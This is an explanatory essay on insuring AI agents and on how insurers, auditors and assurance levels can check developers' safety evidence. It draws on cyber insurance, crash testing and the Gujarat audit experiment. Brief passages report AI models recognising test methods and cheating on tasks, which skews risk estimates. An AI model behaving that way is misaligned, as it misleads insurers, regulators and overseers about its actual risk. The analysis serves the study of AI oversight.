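Fire insurance shows what a more mature system could look like. American property insurers use a schedule that scores each community from 0 to 105.5 on its fire service, water supply and emergency communications, and better scores lead to lower premiums. Trout and colleagues imagine a similar score for AI agents that combines safeguards, monitoring, test results and governance. Someone would have to decide how many points a safeguard such as a filter is worth, and so far there are few insurance claims to base that on.

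### Turning evidence into policy conditions

An insurer that can't estimate how much a filter reduces losses can still require the shop to keep it on. Conditions like this need less precise evidence than discounts because the insurer only has to think the filter is worth having. They also address a weakness of the annual questionnaire, since the shop has to keep its promises all year.

Insurers can also make certification a condition of cover. If a shop misrepresents its certification or lets it lapse, the insurer may have grounds to dispute a claim. Trout and colleagues suggest two rounds of audits, with time in between to fix problems. Firms that fix them keep their terms, while the rest face a higher premium or lose their cover at renewal.

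Insurers need records to apply exclusions. Many want to avoid paying for failures in the underlying model, so after a loss they have to work out whether the model or the shop's own set-up was at fault. An investigator might rerun the conversation on the model without the shop's instructions and filters, and see whether it invents the same refund. This works only if the shop has kept the conversation and knows which model version was running. Even then, a model that makes a mistake once in 10,000 attempts probably won't repeat it in a rerun.

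Model providers and cloud companies could eventually supply much of this information directly, including which version the shop uses, whether it has switched off the provider's content filter, and how often the provider blocks its requests. Insurers would then depend less on what the shop tells them. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to go through a more labour-intensive stage first, in which they learn from frequent audits which controls matter.

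Conditions can also hurt customers. If a shop turns its filter off for two days to install an update and then has a loss that the filter would not have prevented, a strictly worded policy could leave it without cover. A fairer condition would let the insurer refuse claims only for losses that the missing safeguard might have prevented, though the insurer and the customer would then have to argue about which losses those were.

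### Why evidence about one system is not enough

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies like the shop's. It collects $195 million and expects about 2,000 losses at $60,000 each, or $120 million. If the losses are independent, the number of losses will be within about 90 of 2,000 in 95% of years, so total claims in those years will be within about $5 million of the expected $120 million.

Losses from AI may be correlated across policyholders. Three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so 300 of the 1,000 policyholders could plausibly use the same model. Suppose a bad update makes that model 100 times as likely to cause a loss, and the fix takes two weeks. Each of the 300 would have about 77,000 interactions in that time and almost eight extra losses. Those losses would cost the insurer $137 million, raising its claims for the year to $257 million, against $195 million in premiums.

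This is accumulation risk, and the accumulation factor of 1.3 is meant to cover it. After the insurer's margin, the factor brings in $36 million a year across the 1,000 policies, which is enough only if such a fortnight happens no more than about once every four years. Even thorough testing of the shop's agent can't show how often a provider will release a bad update. Two insurers whose policyholders have identical test results could still face very different risks if one's customers are spread across ten models and the other's all use the same one.

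Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, aicentral reports. He is more worried about a failure in a widely used model that produces thousands of claims at once. Something a little like this happened in 2025, when OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more flattering and agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later after many users found it sycophantic. A single court ruling that widens companies' liability for AI could also lead to many claims at once.

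The tests themselves can cause correlated error. If insurers price every policy with the same testing method and the models have learned to recognise it, the estimates will all be too low. The errors then no longer cancel across policies, and $195,000 is too low a price even though it is the best estimate for each shop.

Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk is currently low or manageable but expect this to change quickly. Providers run several models with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup helps when a model goes offline, but much less when the model keeps working and gives wrong answers that nobody notices.

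Some evidence about individual systems would still be useful. A bad update would not affect a $100 refund limit in the payment software, but it could weaken a filter that runs on the same model as the agent. Testers could swap in a deliberately worse model and measure how much damage the shop's other safeguards prevent. An insurer could reasonably discount both the accumulation factor and the system factor for the payment limit, but only the system factor for the filter.

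Insurers would also need to know how many of their policyholders rely on each model provider. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody tracks this systematically. For now, insurers mostly exclude failures at the model provider and keep coverage limits in the tens of millions of dollars. A shop with good test results may pay less for its policy, but under such an exclusion it would cover its own losses from a provider's bad update.

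## Whether insurers' requirements reduce losses

An insurer that gives discounts for filters and makes monitoring a condition of cover is doing part of a regulator's job. These policies can be profitable without making anyone safer, for example if they attract firms that were already careful. Testing whether the requirements reduce losses means comparing customers' losses with what they would have been without the requirements.

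### Insurers as private regulators

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for relying on insurers in a 2012 article, which the Cato Institute has published in condensed form. They argue that insurers often know better than their customers which precautions work and have reasons to spread them, whereas economists usually associate insurance with moral hazard. Once a customer has paid its premium, the insurer keeps whatever it saves by preventing a loss. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can also require it, charge less than its rivals and win their customers.

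Pricing has an advantage over a legal requirement because each customer can decide whether the precaution is worth its cost. If a filter cuts the premium by $10,000, a shop will install it if that costs $4,000 but not if it costs $15,000, whereas a law would require it in both cases.

Insurers can also gain from precautions that help several customers. LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police recover stolen cars, deters thieves from stealing other cars too. Its buyer isn't rewarded for protecting the neighbours, so too few people buy it, but an insurer that covers many of those cars benefits. Auto insurers often give a 20% discount for installing LoJack.

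Enforcement can also be cheap, because an insurer can check a customer's application answers only when that customer makes a claim. If two customers in 100 claim each year, the insurer investigates two applications, and the other 98 customers still have a reason to tell the truth.

### Why insurers may do less than this

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, answered in 2022 that insurance weakens a policyholder's reasons to take care, and that most of what insurers do to reduce losses only restores some of those reasons. Suppose an uninsured shop's chatbot would cause four harmful errors a year. If the shop buys insurance without conditions, it becomes careless and the number rises to six. The insurer's conditions bring it down to five. The conditions prevent one error a year, but the shop's customers are worse off than if it had never bought the policy.

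Competition is one thing that holds insurers back from doing more, because it discourages them from asking hard questions. Nurse, Axon and colleagues (2020) held a focus group with 12 cyber-insurance professionals for *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance*. The participants said that small firms treat detailed scrutiny as an obstacle to buying, so insurers may end up using little more than a basic form. One claims specialist said that too many questions put customers off, but too few cause the insurer problems later.

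Insurers also have little data on new risks. They usually sell small policies and wait for claims, and they learn nothing about precautions in the meantime.

Finally, rivals share the gains from safety research. Suppose an insurer with 10% of the market spends $1 million to find a precaution that saves the whole industry $5 million. Its share of the saving is $500,000, so the insurer loses money on research that was worth doing for the industry as a whole.

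A liability insurer may also find it cheaper to prevent lawsuits than to prevent harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites research finding that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them on avoiding lawsuits. An AI insurer could similarly advise a shop to delete its chatbot's logs, which might lower the insurer's payouts but would destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

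Trout, who works for an AI insurer and was lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, reviewed the studies on both sides and found mixed results. One American study looked at drivers who let their insurer record their driving in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and the drivers who signed up then became 30% safer. This is unusually good evidence because the study separates how careful the drivers already were from how much their driving changed.

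Studies of pollution insurance suggest that cover for small, frequent spills sometimes makes firms more careless, while cover for disasters such as leaking storage tanks makes them safer. Trout argues that this is because insurers work harder to prevent losses when a single loss could cost them a great deal. Industry insiders told him that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention. The highest limits on standalone AI policies are about half that.

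### Where insurers paid for safety evidence

#### Electrical equipment

In 1894 property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories (UL) because electricity had brought new fire hazards. They paid for research into those hazards, for written standards and for a programme to certify equipment. UL tested whether products met the standards. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers came to rely on the UL mark when deciding whether to provide cover, and lawmakers later wrote the mark into law.

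It is much harder to say how many fires this prevented. Wiring, building materials and fire services all changed over the same decades, and once most buyers insisted on the mark, few uncertified products were left for comparison. The case is good evidence that insurers can get a standard adopted, but weaker evidence of how much the standard reduced fires.

#### Crash tests

American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crash-tests new vehicles and publishes ratings of how well they protect the people inside. Manufacturers redesign their vehicles to get better ratings. Regulators can then raise the legal minimum, and the institute makes its tests harder.

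Trout and colleagues' most specific estimate concerns rollovers. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in vehicles from model years 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and they credit much of the difference to changes that IIHS ratings prompted. But newer vehicles differ in many ways, and federal standards changed too, so the ratings alone probably reduced the risk by less than 27%. Trout and colleagues also give IIHS some credit for the 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, but that fall had so many causes, including better roads and medical care, that it is weak evidence of what insurers contributed.

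#### Building codes

Insurers developed many of the fire prevention standards that courts and lawmakers later adopted. They also pay for research on how buildings survive storms and fires, and for grades of communities' building codes. A unit of Verisk assigns these grades, from 1 to 10, based on the codes and how well communities enforce them. Insurers can charge less where the grade is good.

People who argue for this kind of work often claim that building codes return $11 for every $1 spent. The figure comes from a 2019 report by the National Institute of Building Sciences, an American non-profit. The figure compares buildings that meet the 2018 model codes with buildings designed to the standards of around 1990, and the $1 is the extra cost of construction.

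The 11-to-1 figure is based on modelled damage from future floods, storms and earthquakes, not on a count of losses that insurers avoided. Some of the benefits, such as fewer deaths and injuries, go mainly to people other than property insurers. Most importantly, the figure measures the value of adopting a code, whoever persuades a town to do so. The return on insurers' grading depends on how many towns adopt or enforce better codes because of their grade, which the figure doesn't measure.

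#### What anaesthesia and nuclear power add

Trout and colleagues report that deaths under anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and that many people see the pooling of malpractice claims as a major reason. Death and permanent brain damage also fell from 56% of claims to 32%. But monitoring equipment improved over the same period, and a share of claims can fall because other kinds of claim become more common.

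After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share incident data. A mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, backed the institute and rewarded good results with lower premiums. Serious incidents then fell sharply. Before the accident, insurers had estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which later proved roughly right, while a government report from the period estimated one per 20,000.

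Trout points out that nearly all the prominent successes involved mutuals. That makes sense, because the owners of a mutual are the firms that benefit when it prevents a loss. They also have good reason to pressure a careless member, since they all pay for its accidents.

### Cyber insurance as the closest test

Cyber insurance is more like AI insurance than car or fire insurance is, because it covers software that changes quickly and that attackers probe for weaknesses. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss expanding the cyber insurance market. The hope was that insurers would learn from claims which security measures work and then reward customers for using them.

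*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurers' requirements have not reduced losses. Most insurers set prices by a firm's revenue and industry, so better security does little to lower the premium. Some insurers require particular security measures, but they ask about security mainly through questionnaires. A firm can truthfully report that it uses multi-factor authentication even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers were largely unprepared. One insurer admitted that it had rebuilt its ransomware model from its own understanding and "not from real data".

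Insurers may even have contributed to cyberattacks by paying ransoms. Avraham and Porat (2023) argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that these payments help hackers fund more attacks, which increases demand for insurance.

Trout and colleagues are more hopeful. They note that cyber insurers now largely agree on some minimum security measures, including multi-factor authentication. But they think insurers could have reduced the damage from ransomware by requiring these measures much earlier.

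#### Matching questionnaires to claims

Several figures in Woods and Seymour's review of security measures came from the broker Marsh McLennan. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) matched security questionnaires completed by client firms to American claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It also counted incidents that firms had reported but that led to no insured loss.

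The analysis turned each answer into a yes or a no, then divided the incident rate among firms that answered no by the rate among firms that answered yes. A ratio of 2 means that firms without the measure were twice as likely to have an incident.

| Security measure | Ratio | Firms that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings on all systems | 5.58 | 96% |
| Central control of administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
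| Fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Running fake phishing emails to train staff, at least yearly | 1.76 | 89% |
| Fixing critical flaws, the most serious kind, within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

The top result depends on the 4% of firms that lacked the measure. If the study had covered 1,000 firms and about 2% of those with the measure had an incident, the ratio of 5.58 would reflect four or five incidents among the 40 firms without it. One more or one fewer incident would change the ratio by about 1.3.

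Some of the results are also implausible as causal effects. Firms that fixed critical flaws quickly did worse than firms that fixed slightly less serious ones quickly. Two of the three questions on multi-factor authentication produced ratios of about 0.85, which would mean that an extra login check makes an attack more likely. It seems more plausible that firms with such checks are larger or more attractive to attackers. Firms that answered yes to all three questions did better, and the ratio of 1.44 in Woods and Seymour's review comes from that result.

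Marsh McLennan analyzed each measure separately and warns readers not to multiply the ratios. Multiplying just the first three in the table would suggest that a firm without those measures is 36 times as likely to have an incident as a firm with them. But firms that adopt one measure tend to adopt the others, so multiplying the ratios partly counts the same good management several times.

In 2025 the company repeated the exercise with newer data. According to Marsh McLennan's press release *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control*, firms that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Each extra 25% of computers protected by intrusion-detection software was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. If that held from no coverage to full coverage, the total fall would be about 34%. Firms whose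 login checks could resist phishing were 9% less likely to have a breach than firms whose checks could not.

Rehearsals mostly prepare a firm for what to do after a breach, so it is surprising to find them among the best ways of preventing one. The 2023 study left out response planning because it considered only measures likely to make attacks less frequent. Two years later, response planning ranked fourth. Marsh McLennan suggests that planning encourages good habits in general. That may be true, but the ranking could also arise because well-run firms, which would have fewer breaches anyway, are more likely to rehearse.

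#### Why this does not show cause

Firms filled in the questionnaires about their own security and had a reason to overstate it, since the answers can affect whether an insurer offers cover and at what price. Insurers also turned away some firms with weak security, so those firms may be missing from the claims data. *Effectiveness of Security Controls* (Seymour and Woods, 2024), a presentation to American insurance regulators, adds that once insurers discover that a product predicts claims, they avoid its users or make them take precautions, so the next study finds a smaller effect.

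Seymour, who worked for the cyber insurer Coalition, and Woods also cite an insurer's finding that firms that hosted certain remote-access products themselves were 11 times as likely to make a claim as firms that used a cloud version or no such product. The products might be insecure, or attackers might target them because they are popular. An insurer needs to know which explanation is right before it pays customers to switch.

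A randomised trial would show whether a security measure reduces losses. An insurer could offer the measure free to a random half of its customers and compare the two groups' claims a year later. If 2% of firms have an incident each year and the measure halves that, the insurer needs about 2,300 firms in each group to detect the effect. Detecting a 13% fall would take about 43,000 in each, more than most insurers could manage alone.

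Loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, don't settle the question either. A cyber insurer with a lower ratio than another may have made its customers safer, but it may also charge more, insure a different kind of firm, or have been lucky enough to avoid one enormous claim. A ratio can also fall over time because prices rose. If an insurer that collects $100 million and pays out $70 million raises its prices by 40% and nothing else changes, its ratio falls from 70% to 50% without a single attack having been prevented. Cyber insurers raised their prices steeply after the ransomware claims, so a better ratio in the following years would be weak evidence of better security.

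### Four ways to pay for AI safety measures

Cyber insurers' experience suggests that an AI insurer should know what it needs to recover before it spends money on its customers' safety.

A discount makes customers safer only if it changes what they do. Suppose an insurer offers each of its 1,000 customers $10,000 off the annual premium for having a good output filter. Four hundred already have one, and another 100 buy one because of the offer. The insurer gives up $5 million a year to get 100 new filters, so each new filter has to save $50,000 a year in claims to cover the discounts. The offer may still be sensible if the 400 would otherwise leave for a cheaper insurer, but that benefit comes from keeping good customers and shouldn't be counted as making anyone safer.

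**Bundled services**, such as monitoring or testing that comes with the policy, depend on customers staying. If monitoring costs the insurer $60,000 to set up for a customer and saves $20,000 a year in claims, the insurer breaks even after three years. If 80% of customers renew each year, the average customer stays for five years and the insurer gains $40,000. If only half renew, the average customer stays for two years, the insurer loses $20,000, and a rival benefits from the monitoring. The law can also be an obstacle. Many American states restrict the gifts and rebates insurers may offer, and Seymour and Woods want regulators to make sure these rules allow safety services. Trout adds that courts can hold an insurer liable if it takes on serious safety work for a customer and does it badly.

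With a **post-incident upgrade**, the insurer pays to replace a system that failed with a better one instead of restoring it. Suppose a shop's AI agent has paid out $50,000 in false refunds and has a 30% chance of doing so again within a year, which an upgrade would cut to 10%. The upgrade would save the insurer an average of $10,000 a year in claims. This works only if investigators find the real cause, which they can't do if the shop kept no logs. The insurer should also expect some improvement without the upgrade, because a bad year is often due to bad luck. And if shops know that the insurer will buy them better safeguards after an incident, some will put off buying their own.

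When one insurer funds safety research, its rivals also benefit from the lower losses. A jointly funded research body would deal with this problem. Trout and colleagues propose one for AI agents, modelled on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). It would study failures that spread between systems and develop protections such as "circuit-breakers" that stop a chain of bad transactions. Suppose it costs $20 million a year and AI claims across the industry total $1 billion. If its members pay half of those claims, they break even when the research cuts claims by 4%. An insurer paying 5% of the claims and funding the research alone would need a 40% cut.

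Competition may still take away the members' gain, since premiums fall when claims fall. Members would then have to profit by selling more policies, which Trout and colleagues expect them to do. The body would also need insurers to share claims data. Trout and colleagues say that exceptions to antitrust law already allow this, but that insurers don't always use them.

An insurer that funds safety work only as far as it reduces the insurer's own claims will leave a lot of useful research unfunded. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argues that legal liability leaves the same gap, because it gives a developer reasons to avoid causing harm but not to pay for safety research that other companies can use for free.

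### What AI has in common with the successful cases

| What helped insurers succeed | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|
| Insurers paid for the harm | Partly. Many policies exclude AI, and the victims often have to sue before anyone pays |
| Losses were common, and insurers kept records of them | Not yet |
| A test measured something close to the harm | For routine errors such as invented refunds, but not for rare disasters |
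| Nobody was trying to defeat the precaution | For honest customers, but not for attackers |
| A few manufacturers could fix the problem for everyone | Largely, because three model providers account for most deployments |
| Insurers shared the cost of research, or their customers owned them | Not yet |

Insurers have reason to care about a safety measure only if they will have to pay when it fails. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), written for a Californian working group on AI policy, warns that insurance will probably not work for AI unless companies are legally liable for the harm they cause. Exclusions weaken insurers' incentive further. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes insurers as already regulating AI, by withdrawing cover rather than setting standards that firms could meet.

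AI has some advantages over the older cases. Trout and colleagues estimate that AI developers take about eight months to learn from a product in use and release an improved one, compared with about ten years for cars. A good precaution could therefore reach users much sooner, but last year's claims are also a poor guide to this year's product. Trout and colleagues also argue that data on AI errors are easier to share than data on cyberattacks, because knowing how often a model invents facts doesn't help an attacker or reveal anyone's personal details.

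This suggests that AI insurers will be best at reducing losses from routine mistakes by systems that nobody is attacking. A group of insurers could pay for a standard test of how often AI systems invent refunds, collect claims from shops that use different filters, and check whether shops with better scores have fewer claims, as car insurers can do with crashes. For attacks on AI systems, cyber insurance is the better guide, and its record gives little reason to expect insurers' requirements to reduce losses much by themselves.

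Trout thinks insurers could do the most good on catastrophic risks, because competition pushes developers to neglect them and no insurer could afford to wait for claims data. But he doesn't expect this without government action, so he proposes a law requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one mutual they own together. The mutual would keep the benefits of its own research, and each member would have a stake in the others' safety. The mutual would still have to price events that have never happened. Trout's review of past catastrophes found that insurers do this fairly well when they know what kind of event to expect, as with nuclear accidents, and badly when they don't, as with the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Covid business closures.

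## How incentives shape the evidence developers supply

Regulators and insurers mostly rely on tests that the developer has run or paid for. A good result can bring the developer approval, a cheaper policy or more customers, and a bad one can prevent all of these. The developer can improve its chances without falsifying anything, because it makes several legitimate choices about every test, and these can push the result in its favor.

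### Where a developer's interest can enter

A company that sells filters has good reason to test them, but little reason to test whether clearer instructions would, at no cost, stop a chatbot from inventing refunds. Outside evaluators don't fully make up for this. According to Brundage and colleagues, when leading developers share non-public information, evaluators mostly study what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and less often study its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues also knew of no outside assessment of a leading company's safety culture.

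The developer also chooses the test and which version of the model to test. In April 2025 Hiscott cited reports that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned version of a new model to a public benchmark and then released a different one. If so, the score could have been accurate and still have misled anyone who used the released model. The developer can also choose how to score the results. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. METR published all of them, but a developer could have shown customers the longest estimate and a regulator worried about dangerous abilities the shortest.

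Developers can make a safety technique look better by choosing when to stop testing. Suppose a filter does nothing, and its seller compares answers with and without it after every 1,000 conversations, stopping as soon as the filter looks better by the usual standard of statistical significance. The useless filter would look better about 2.5% of the time with a single planned analysis, but about 10% of the time with ten looks at the data. In red teaming, the developer gains by stopping early because a shorter test is more likely to miss a jailbreak. If a tester needs ten hours on average to find one, and is equally likely to find it in any hour, a five-hour test will miss it about 61% of the time and a forty-hour test about 2%. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks, and often only days.

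Developers also choose which results to publish. Suppose a seller tests its filter at five shops, and invented refunds fall by 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%. The average is 50%, but a brochure covering only the best three shops could report an average of 65% without including a false figure. Outsiders often can't tell when this has happened. The documents that developers publish with new models sometimes omit who ran a test or how they ran it. A summary can also be more favorable than the results behind it, as with Anthropic's claim that its automated researchers' fixes did not degrade capabilities.

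A developer that would fail its own standard can change the standard. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened the commitments in their safety frameworks without clear justification. Without a log of changes, an outsider can't easily tell whether a company dropped a threshold because it was badly designed or because the next model would have crossed it.

Outside testing takes some of these choices away from the developer, but the developer usually still chooses the testers and decides what they can see. Most evaluators get the same access as any customer. The few with more access work under confidential contracts and need the developer's goodwill to test its next model, which gives them a reason to soften harsh findings. Companies often decline to rule out training on an evaluator's questions. Brundage and colleagues also describe developers changing a model partway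 through an evaluation, which can invalidate the earlier results.

Some reviews from 2025 show what better access makes possible. Anthropic let METR review its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, including its methods, test results and descriptions of safeguards. METR also read an unredacted version of one safety document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Before releasing its gpt-oss model, OpenAI invited outsiders to criticise drafts of its risk assessment. But METR's analysis of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex-Max relied partly on private statements from OpenAI about what it expected of its future models, which METR could not check.

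### What sponsorship does to medical evidence

Nobody seems to have measured how much a developer's interest changes the results of AI safety tests, but medical researchers have measured the equivalent effect many times. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

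| Feature of the study | How often company-sponsored studies had it, relative to others (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness that favoured the product | 1.27 times (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Results on harms that favoured the product | 1.37 times (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Overall conclusions that favoured the product | 1.34 times (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusions that agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 times (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |
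| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 times (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |

If 60 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, the first figure implies that about 76 of every 100 company-sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the certainty of that figure as moderate, but rated certainty as low for overall conclusions and very low for harms, where the interval is too wide to show anything.

Sponsored studies did at least as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, such as blinding, how the researchers assigned patients and whether they followed them to the end. The reviewers therefore concluded that the bias comes from something those checks don't capture. Medical Xpress (2017) lists ways a sponsor can influence a study, including how it frames the question, which results it reports and the "spin" it puts on them. A regulator that checks only whether a filter test had a large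 sample and blind labelling would miss most of these.

Some of the gap may not come from bias, because companies presumably pay for trials of drugs they expect to succeed, and that would produce more favourable results even if every trial were fair. The same caution applies to the figures in another study. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92.1%), compared with 85 of 106 that also had other funding (80.1%). Perhaps public funders are more willing to back doubtful ideas. Even so, a reader who can't tell whether bias or the choice of drugs explains the gap should trust a seller's result less than an outsider's, which is why the illustrative grading scheme lowers the grade by one level when the tester stands to gain.

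### The Gujarat audit experiment

An experiment with polluting factories in India provides much stronger evidence about cause. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. A private auditor, whom the plant chooses and pays, visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, which they picked at random. For two years those plants had a different system:

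- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

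The other plants still hired their own auditors and paid them about $480 on average. The measurements cost more than that at most plants, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers had the colleges repeat measurements at a sample of these plants too, and found that 29% of the audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

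Under the new system, the share of false reports was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80%. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests the problem was mainly the incentives and not a few dishonest firms. Gujarat already had sensible rules to protect the audits. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. These rules were not enough while the plant chose and paid the auditor.

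The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. For example, auditors who weren't checked could take a higher fee without doing better work, and checks alone would do little if plants could still choose lenient auditors.

A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives preliminary results from a separate test in which the researchers raised government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been chance. The audit and inspection results are too close to prove that better audits work better than more inspections, but they give a regulator little reason to expect much from more inspections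 alone.

Gujarat's regulator changed its rules in 2015 to require random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator also adopted fixed fees.

Repeat checks would be harder to adapt to AI than they seem. A smokestack that emits too much today will probably still do so in ten days, but a developer may have replaced its model by then. The developer would have to keep the tested version running for the checkers. Repeat checks also deter less when each auditor does few audits. If checkers repeat a fifth of audits, an auditor who falsifies four of 15 has a 59% chance of being caught at least once, while one who falsifies one of two has a 20% chance. With so few leading AI developers, an overseer might have to repeat part of every audit.

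### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much an audit relied on the company's word. The levels range from a short review of one system to checks designed to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Duration and rough cost | Feasible when (estimated in January 2026) |
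|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | The company's account of how it trained the model and what other systems it runs | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of training and test logs, safety cases, records of decisions and incidents, and staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment in methods and in protecting trade secrets |
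| AAL-3, high | Any model, document or decision, including the models' internals, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus surprise inspections and tests of the computing hardware by several independent teams | Very little, though a completely new way of cheating could still succeed | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

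They call the cost figures very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI (roughly, general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In their view, METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report was among the first audits at AAL-1.

An assurance level describes confidence in the auditor's conclusion, which may be that a safeguard is useless. If a developer claims that a filter stops 95% of harmful answers, even an AAL-1 auditor could usefully test it by running its own questions with the filter on and off, so that the developer doesn't choose the test. The auditor would still have to trust the developer about whether customers get the same version.

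At AAL-2 the auditor could confirm that customers get that version. It could also repeat a sample of the developer's tests, which would expose some of the selective reporting. Brundage and colleagues say this level can detect cherry-picked evaluation results. The mark-downs for bias and selective publication might then shrink or disappear.

AAL-3 would let the auditor look for every test the developer had run on the filter, including abandoned ones. AAL-4 would add less to the evidence about the filter, since it is mainly meant to rule out hidden models and secret training runs. AAL-4 matters more for an agreement between countries that don't trust each other.

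A higher audit level doesn't make a benchmark a better measure of harm. An AAL-3 auditor who relied on stored questions would be very sure of a figure that was little help to an insurer in predicting claims. Cost also limits where the levels are useful. An AAL-1 audit costs more than the $195,000 premium in the example of the shop's agent, so shops would have to rely on audits of the companies that supply their models and filters.

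### Remedies and their weaknesses

#### Registering tests and reporting them fully

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record their questions, measurements and criteria for success before they see any results. The seller of the useless filter would have to state in advance that it would analyse the data once, after 10,000 conversations. Looking at the data ten times would then visibly breach the plan.

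A developer can get round a test register by testing in private first and registering only the test it knows it will pass. The register works best when an outsider runs the registered test on questions the developer hasn't seen. Red teaming is hard to register in detail, because a good attacker changes plan after each failure. The developer could still register the number of hours, the testers' access and a promise to publish whatever the testers find.

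Reporting standards apply after the test is done. In December 2025 a group of evaluation organisations, including METR, formed the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard, AEF-1, covers who the evaluator was, what they examined, any limits on access or publication, and financial ties to the developer. This helps a reader notice that a red-teaming exercise lasted only five hours, but it can't make the exercise longer. A developer that finds the standard inconvenient can also hire an evaluator that doesn't follow it.

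#### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. OpenAI's later agreements with four assessors were a step toward this. An evaluator who is there all year can see tests left out of published reports and notice when a team stops testing early or changes a threshold the week before a release.

The drawback is that embedded evaluators can become close to the people whose work they judge, and may hope for a job with them. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, in either direction, though they accept that long ones may be impractical when so few people have the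 skills.

The terms on which embedded evaluators are appointed matter as much as their working inside the company. If the company picks the evaluators, can end their contracts and has to approve what they publish, they are in much the same position as Gujarat's old auditors. They need a fixed term, the right to see any test they ask for, and somewhere to report when the company refuses. With those rights, they could do much of what AAL-3 requires.

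#### Random assignment and pooled fees

Random assignment stops a developer from choosing a lenient auditor. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, the state had 42 audit firms, all qualified to do much the same job. AI has far fewer auditors, and they specialise. Apollo Research mostly tests for deception and SecureBio for biological risks, so a random draw could assign a deception expert to inspect a biological-weapons filter. A regulator could draw at random within each specialism, but if only two organisations can do the work, the developer will soon know both well.

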